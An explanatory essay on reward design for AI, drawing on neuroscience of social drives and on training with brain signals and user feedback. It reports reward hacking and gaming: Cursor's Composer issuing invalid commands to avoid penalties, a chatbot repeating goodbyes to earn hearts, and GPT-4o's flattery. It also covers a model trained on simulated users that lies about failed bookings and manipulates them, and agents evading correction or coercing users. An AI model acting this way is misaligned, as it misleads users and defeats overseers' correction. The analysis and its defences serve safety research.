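Hunger and thirst would not make an agent care about anyone. The physicist and AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is looking for the innate drives behind human kindness, in the hope that engineers could build something similar. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum, starts out knowing nothing and learns over a lifetime. The steering subsystem, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on genetically specified circuits. According to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, the steering subsystem sets the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape what the learning subsystem learns.

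Byrnes's model for a social drive is a group of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus. As *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes, when these neurons are active the animal feels hungry, finds food rewarding, and becomes less fertile and less sensitive to pain. Byrnes expects similar small circuits to produce drives such as the wish for admiration. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes sorts the resulting rewards into four kinds:

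| | The other person's happiness or suffering | The other person's attitude to oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and people one admires | Sympathy: wanting them to be happy | Approval: wanting them to like and respect one |
| Enemies | Schadenfreude: wanting them to suffer | Provocation: wanting to pick fights with them |

Genes cannot specify in advance which pattern of activity in the cortex will come to mean "my friend is in pain", because the cortex learns its concepts from experience. Byrnes's proposed solution in *Reward Function Design* starts with simple innate detectors for human faces, voices and touch. While these detect a real person, a second circuit learns which thoughts go with a person's presence. It later responds to those thoughts even when nobody is there, so merely thinking of a friend's suffering is unpleasant.

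The second circuit must also stop learning when no one is present. Suppose that the thought of a friend's pain produces a reward of −1, and that the circuit shrinks this reward by 10% each time the thought occurs with no one present. After 20 such thoughts, the reward is about −0.12, and the friend's pain hardly matters. If the circuit learns only when someone is present, the reward stays at −1. Byrnes suggests that this is partly why most people do not learn to exploit their absent friends.

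Most artificial reward functions depend only on what the agent visibly does or brings about. Byrnes calls them "behaviourist" and argues that they cannot distinguish honesty from undetected dishonesty. Suppose a lie gains the agent 2 points, being caught loses it 10, and one lie in ten is caught. A lie then earns 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 point on average, so training encourages lying. A reward that also depended on the agent's thoughts could penalise the intention to lie. To build one, engineers would have to read the relevant thoughts from the agent's network, and the agent might learn to represent a lie in a form that their software does not recognise.

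Imagined approval can be rewarding too. Byrnes suggests that people constantly imagine how they look to those they admire, and that pride is the small reward they get from this. Someone who takes pride in keeping promises has a reason to keep one now, whatever the later consequences. Byrnes would like an AI system to have some desires like this, which don't depend only on later consequences. For example, it could choose between plans by judging both how many paperclips each would produce and whether people would remain in control throughout. If it cared only about the final outcome, it could seize control and hand it back at the end.

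In 2025 Byrnes called for a research field devoted to reward function design. Byrnes argued that human social instincts seem to prove that some reward functions lead to agents that are not ruthless, and that researchers should find out how.

### Values shared with other mammals

Sarma and Hay's *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) had proposed a related starting point, which is to describe human values using affective neuroscience (the study of the brain systems behind emotion) and behaviour found in all mammals. A follow-up, *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety* (2018), divides human values into three parts: those shared with other mammals, the products of human thought, and the results of several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. An AI system could begin with this outline and refine it by observing and interacting with people.

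Starting with an outline could reduce how much a system has to learn from behaviour, but neither paper tests this. The mammalian part may also contribute less than its name suggests. Mammals care for their young, but they also fight over territory and rank. A rule against child labour draws on the tendency to care and restrains the tendency to compete, and it came from argument and politics. An engineer who copied only the mammalian part would have to get such rules from somewhere else.

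### Objections to copying social drives

Nobody has yet found in humans the circuits that Byrnes describes. Byrnes replies in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* that rodent experiments have clearly shown that groups of neurons in the hypothalamus can produce innate social reactions. This makes similar human circuits plausible, but an engineer would need to know what they compute to write a reward function based on them. Finding neurons that make a mouse care for its young or attack does not explain how a person comes to feel sympathy for a stranger in a news report.

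People who have these drives also act cruelly, and Byrnes's table includes two drives that encourage cruelty, schadenfreude and provocation. A designer could leave those two out, but Byrnes traces compassion and spite to the same circuit, so the designer would also have to make sure that the agent never came to treat anyone as an enemy. The division into friends and enemies may also be too simple. A reader of *Social drives 1* pointed to a survey in Afghanistan in which 65% of respondents said they would save a surrendering enemy fighter who had killed someone close to them, and 31% said they would not.

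The strength of each drive also matters. In a discussion of *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes attributes sociopathy mainly to very weak approval and sympathy rewards, and suggests that the desire to dominate others comes from a separate drive that may remain strong. An engineer who included the right drives but set their relative strengths badly might therefore build an agent that resembles a sociopath.

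In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tae Wan Kim objects to copying human values at all, and warns against the naturalistic fallacy of concluding that something is good because people value it. Kim prefers to anchor AI systems in explicit ethical concepts. Byrnes's programme can partly avoid this objection, since it treats human drives as examples to learn from and does not require engineers to copy all of them. Choosing which drives to keep is still an ethical judgement, which engineers cannot derive from neuroscience.

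Drives that work in people may also fail without a human childhood. On Byrnes's account, years in the physical company of others shape people's compassion. An AI system that learned mostly from text or simulations would lack this experience. Its designers could replace the innate face and voice detectors with labels marking when a person is present, and could choose which people it met. But if the circuit stopped learning whenever no one was present, it might not adapt as the agent's concepts changed. A system that learned far more than any human might eventually think about people in terms that the circuit no longer recognised.

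An agent may not want what its reward function rewards, even if the function is well designed. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of people who refuse an addictive drug despite the reward it would bring, as in the heroin case discussed earlier. Some take medicines that block the drug's effects. If someone had designed the human reward function, they would see these people as tampering with it. An AI system might likewise tamper with a reward for kindness.

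Training the agent until its desires match the reward more closely also teaches it to exploit every mistake in the reward function. Stopping earlier leaves it with desires that depend on the order of its experiences and may not extend sensibly to new situations. Byrnes offers no solution to this dilemma. Byrnes also has no proof that an approval reward would fail in a highly capable AI system, but admitted to "strong concerns" that it would in the discussion of *6 reasons*.

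## What happens when an agent optimises a human reaction

A person's reaction can be good evidence of how well an agent is doing, but it may become poor evidence once the agent trains on it. Suppose a decoder uses signals from a headset to estimate how satisfied someone is with an assistant's answers, and the assistant receives that estimate as its reward. The assistant might lay out text so that the reader's eye movements produce a voltage that the decoder misclassifies as satisfaction. A better decoder would solve that problem, but the assistant might still produce real satisfaction without giving a good answer, by flattering the reader. It might also change the reader, who could come to depend on it or to expect less of it.

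### Searching for whatever excites the brain

In *Towards generative AI-based fMRI paradigms*, Gallitto, Englert and colleagues (2025) let an agent control what people saw and rewarded it using live fMRI. They call this method reinforcement learning via brain feedback. Ten people watched a flickering checkerboard in a scanner. On each trial, the agent chose the checkerboard's contrast and flicker speed, and its reward was the response in the primary visual cortex. The checkerboard appeared for 5 seconds, followed by 11 seconds of rest, so a run of 35 trials took about nine minutes.

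In all 20 runs, two for each person, the agent came to favour the highest contrast on its list. Gallitto and colleagues also report a preferred speed of 18 flickers per second, plus or minus 10, but this is an average of runs with conflicting results. The favoured speed was at the top of the range in 11 runs, at the bottom in 8 and in the middle in 1. For five of the ten people, the two runs ended at opposite extremes.

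The agent targeted visual activity, not reward, so it did not matter whether anyone enjoyed the checkerboard. The studies described earlier suggest that an agent targeting the ventral striatum in the same way might settle on money, food, erotic pictures or something new. If the agent could stimulate the brain directly, it might find something like the electrical current that rats press a lever to receive. Gallitto and colleagues hope to use their method to generate text, video or music that relieves pain or anxiety. They would then need to check that patients felt better, not only that the chosen brain region had responded.

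Because testing every stimulus on a person is slow, *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) does much of its search for images using a network that predicts the EEG response to a picture. The search rewards images whose predicted response resembles a target. The predictions of the best of nine such networks had an average correlation of 0.34 with real EEG. This is close to the limit of about 0.39 estimated from noise in the recordings, but it accounts for only about 11% of the variation. An image can score well because the network predicts the wrong response to it, and this search collects no human responses that would reveal the mistake. The paper also reports experiments with people; the one on emotion used participants' own ratings instead of EEG.

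### Why the best score is an overestimate

The highest score exaggerates an answer's quality even when the decoder's errors are random. Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers and keeps the one with the highest decoded score. Each score is the answer's true quality plus noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance. True quality is measured in standard deviations from its mean.

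The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about

2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5

Quality and noise contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average half of a high score is quality and half is noise. The winning answer scores 3.5 units, but its quality is about 1.8. With a perfect decoder, the winning answer would have had a quality of 2.5.

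If r is the correlation between score and quality, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has a true quality of 2.51 × r on average. Herzog and colleagues' EEG estimates of striatal activity had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual activity. Even if striatal activity were a perfect measure of quality, the answer that scored highest on these estimates would have a true quality of only about 0.8 units.

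Searching through more answers still helps when the noise is normally distributed. The best of 10,000 answers would score about 5.4 and be worth about 2.7. But the overestimate also grows, from 1.8 to 2.7.

The outcome is worse if the noise is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that, besides the ordinary noise, one recording in 100 contains a muscle twitch that adds 10 units to the score. There is a 63% chance that a twitch affects at least one of the 100 answers, and an affected answer will then almost certainly win, whatever its quality. The winner's average true quality falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. A decoder with normal noise and the same overall correlation with quality would have selected an answer with an average quality of about 1.45, so the correlation alone is not enough to predict how well a decoder will select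 among many answers.

If the errors in the scores follow certain heavy-tailed distributions, in which the largest errors have no typical size, searching longer eventually makes the result worse. The highest scores come almost entirely from very large errors, so the true quality of the highest-scoring answer falls back towards the average.

### Hearts, thumbs and surviving code

Nobody has yet trained an agent at scale on brain signals, but companies have trained language models on other reactions from millions of users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained a network to predict which chatbot messages users would mark with a heart symbol. About one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers tested the network on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of which Meta had trained for hearts. The network's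 average prediction for each version had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts.

They then added the prediction to rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on at least a million prompts each:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
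| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who had not finished. Both models trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Users did send more hearts, so even a perfect prediction of hearts would not have prevented the problem. The very high correlation had held among models that were not trained for hearts, and it did not predict what such training would do.

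OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It completed the update on April 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped to weaken the main reward signal that had limited flattery. The few users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. The update included several other changes, and OpenAI did not report the effect of the ratings alone. In an earlier statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company attributed the problem to focusing too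 much on short-term feedback.

Studies from 2026 suggest that human feedback only partly explains sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with users. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. However, these models learned from collected pairs of answers, not from their own users' reactions.

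How much feedback favours agreement also depends on who gives it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three sets of human preferences, calculating how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer to the less agreeable one. Overall, the difference was between 1.5 and 10.6 percentage points, and people often preferred agreement when the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points among people voting on a public website, 3.4 among paid workers playing the part of a user, and −2.3 in a project that recruited annotators from five countries to study diverse values. A brain sensor is supposed to capture the user's unguarded reaction, which may therefore reward flattery more than someone else's considered judgement does.

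Feedback that reflects consequences can work better. The software company Cursor retrains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that 2.28% more of the model's edits stayed in users' code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. They argue that real users also expose cheating by the model, because people who need working code notice when it doesn't provide it.

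Composer learned two ways to avoid penalties without completing the task. The training software originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue one on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The engineers noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Researchers often discard EEG recordings spoiled by movement, so an agent trained on EEG could similarly avoid a bad score by startling the person into moving.

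### Changing the person

People get used to things, and an agent can gain from that. Suppose that the decoded signal is a reward prediction error. An assistant whose answers are always worth 10 would soon earn nothing. If it instead gave answers worth 10 and 0 at random, the user would expect 5, and the errors would be +5 and −5. Dopamine neurons signal disappointments less strongly than pleasant surprises. If disappointments registered at a quarter of the strength, the average signal would be

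(5 − 1.25) / 2 ≈ 1.9

The assistant would earn more by giving a useless answer half the time than by always giving the best one.

An agent can also influence what people believe and do. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on feedback from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another task, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, those who tried it had a pleasant experience and then rated the model more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and more users tried the harmful activity.

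When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Mixing safety examples into training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, although it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

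Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to be exploitable, and they acknowledge that the task in which harmful choices lead to pleasant outcomes is unrealistic. The experiments show what behaviour this kind of training can produce, but not how often that behaviour would occur with real people.

Real users may change too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, and that sycophancy increased users' trust in the models. A user who trusts a flattering model may use it more and rate it more highly. If developers train on those ratings, the next version will probably flatter more.

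### Silver and Sutton's proposal

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn more from the consequences of their actions. If experts rate a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant cannot discover good advice that experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from the agent's environment. A fitness assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. Rewards could also come from a person's report of how a cake tasted or how much a headache hurt. The paper's list of possible signals includes pleasure and pain.

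They recognise that no single measure would suffice, and suggest that a neural network should combine many signals according to the user's goal. The agent would maximise the combined signal, while a second process gradually adjusted the combination to maximise the user's satisfaction. In a podcast, Silver applied this to the paperclip thought experiment, saying that a system that received people's distress signals would change course once its paperclips began to upset them.

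In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), Byrnes replies that a capable agent could get all these signals by other means. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint-shaking machine, drug the user to make them sleep longer, or force the user to exercise. If the reward depends on signs of happiness and distress, the agent could coerce or alter people so that they show the rewarded signs. Byrnes argues that choosing the combination of signals by user satisfaction does not help if every available combination would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

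At present, programmers can switch an agent off and correct its reward when it misbehaves. Byrnes expects this to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. Byrnes exempted the language models of 2025 from the worst of this prediction because they had learned most of their behaviour from human writing. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would instead learn mainly from reward.

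The two sides differ over whether the user's feedback can correct the agent before the agent can control the feedback. With the paint shaker, feedback probably can, since users know whether they have been walking. The simulated booking assistant is harder because the users were satisfied with a lie they could not check. Silver and Sutton's scheme would not have corrected the lie until the user arrived without a ticket. Consequences that people eventually notice therefore give some protection against a weak agent, but not against the kind Byrnes describes, which can prevent people from noticing or objecting.

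### How much the defences help

The simplest defence is to give the reaction a small weight. In the robot-arm experiments described earlier, success fell when the brain signal's weight was too high, and Meta's chatbot showed obvious cheating only at the higher weight. But the lower weight still produced about a third of the extra hearts that the higher weight did, and more than 60% of the increase in goodbyes. Meta also used a Kullback-Leibler penalty, which did not prevent this increase.

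A small weight limits the damage only if the score is capped. In the example with muscle twitches, a twitch would still add a whole unit of reward at a weight of 0.1. If the designer caps scores at 3 and chooses at random among the answers that reach the cap, the average true quality of the chosen answer rises from 0.8 to about 1.1, because a twitch no longer automatically beats a good answer.

Engineers can also collect all the reactions before training starts. As with a brain-based regulariser, this stops the agent from manipulating the people recorded, but not from exploiting a network that predicts their reactions. The agent can also learn to flatter if those people liked flattery. Meta's network learned from past hearts, and the goodbyes still appeared. The protection ends if developers release the agent, collect new reactions and train again. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues,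 2026) describes 15 generations of Meta's social chatbots built in such a cycle. The developers relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences because users' behaviour was too noisy. In the end, they used predictions of two user reactions, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, only to select training examples.

A second decoder can expose chance errors. If its noise is independent of the first decoder's, it will give the answer that the first decoder ranked best out of 100 an average score of 1.8, showing that the original 3.5 was too high. This check works less well if the decoders share a weakness, such as giving higher scores to answers that please people by flattering them. If half of the noise variance is common to both, the second score will average about 2.7, which is still 0.9 too high. Developers also need to keep the second decoder out of training and out of the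 choice between finished models, or they will start selecting for its errors too.

Testing on new people has similar limits. Comparing their reactions with those of long-term users to the same answers can show whether the long-term users have changed. But the users who tried OpenAI's update before its release apparently liked it, and later users might also have liked it at first. Small groups can also miss the people most at risk. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random group of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

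The most cautious option is to train the agent on something else and use the reaction only as an alarm. An unexpected rise in signs of distress would prompt an investigation, but the agent would get no reward for suppressing them. Developers have to act on the alarm, which OpenAI did not do when its testers felt uneasy. They also have to respond in the right way. Suppose half of all new versions are harmful, and the alarm flags 80% of those and 10% of the safe ones. If the developer discards each flagged version and tries a fresh one, about 18% of the versions that pass will be harmful, however many it tries. But if the developer keeps adjusting one harmful version until the alarm stops, a change that hides the harm will pass as easily as one that removes it.
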